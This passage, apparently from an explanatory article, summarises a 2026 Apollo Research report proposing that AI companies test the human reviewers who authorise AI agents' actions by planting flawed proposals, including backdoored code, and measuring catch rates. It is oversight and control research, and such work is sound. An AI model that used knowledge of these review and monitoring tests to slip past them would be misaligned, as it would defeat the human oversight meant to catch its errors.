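*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes the same method for people who authorise AI agents' actions inside AI companies. A company would mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and report the share of flawed proposals that its staff overrode. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers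 behind those monitors.

In such a test, the company must be able to withdraw a planted proposal before it takes effect, and should also count how many sound proposals the same reviewers reject. It also needs to plant enough errors, because a reviewer who catches 17 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere between about 62 and 97 percent. Pistillo and colleagues add that people who suspect a test behave differently, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. If the students' results carry over, planting backdoors in code would train reviewers to find backdoors but not a misread instruction, so the planted errors would have to cover the mistakes the AI really makes, and change as those mistakes change.
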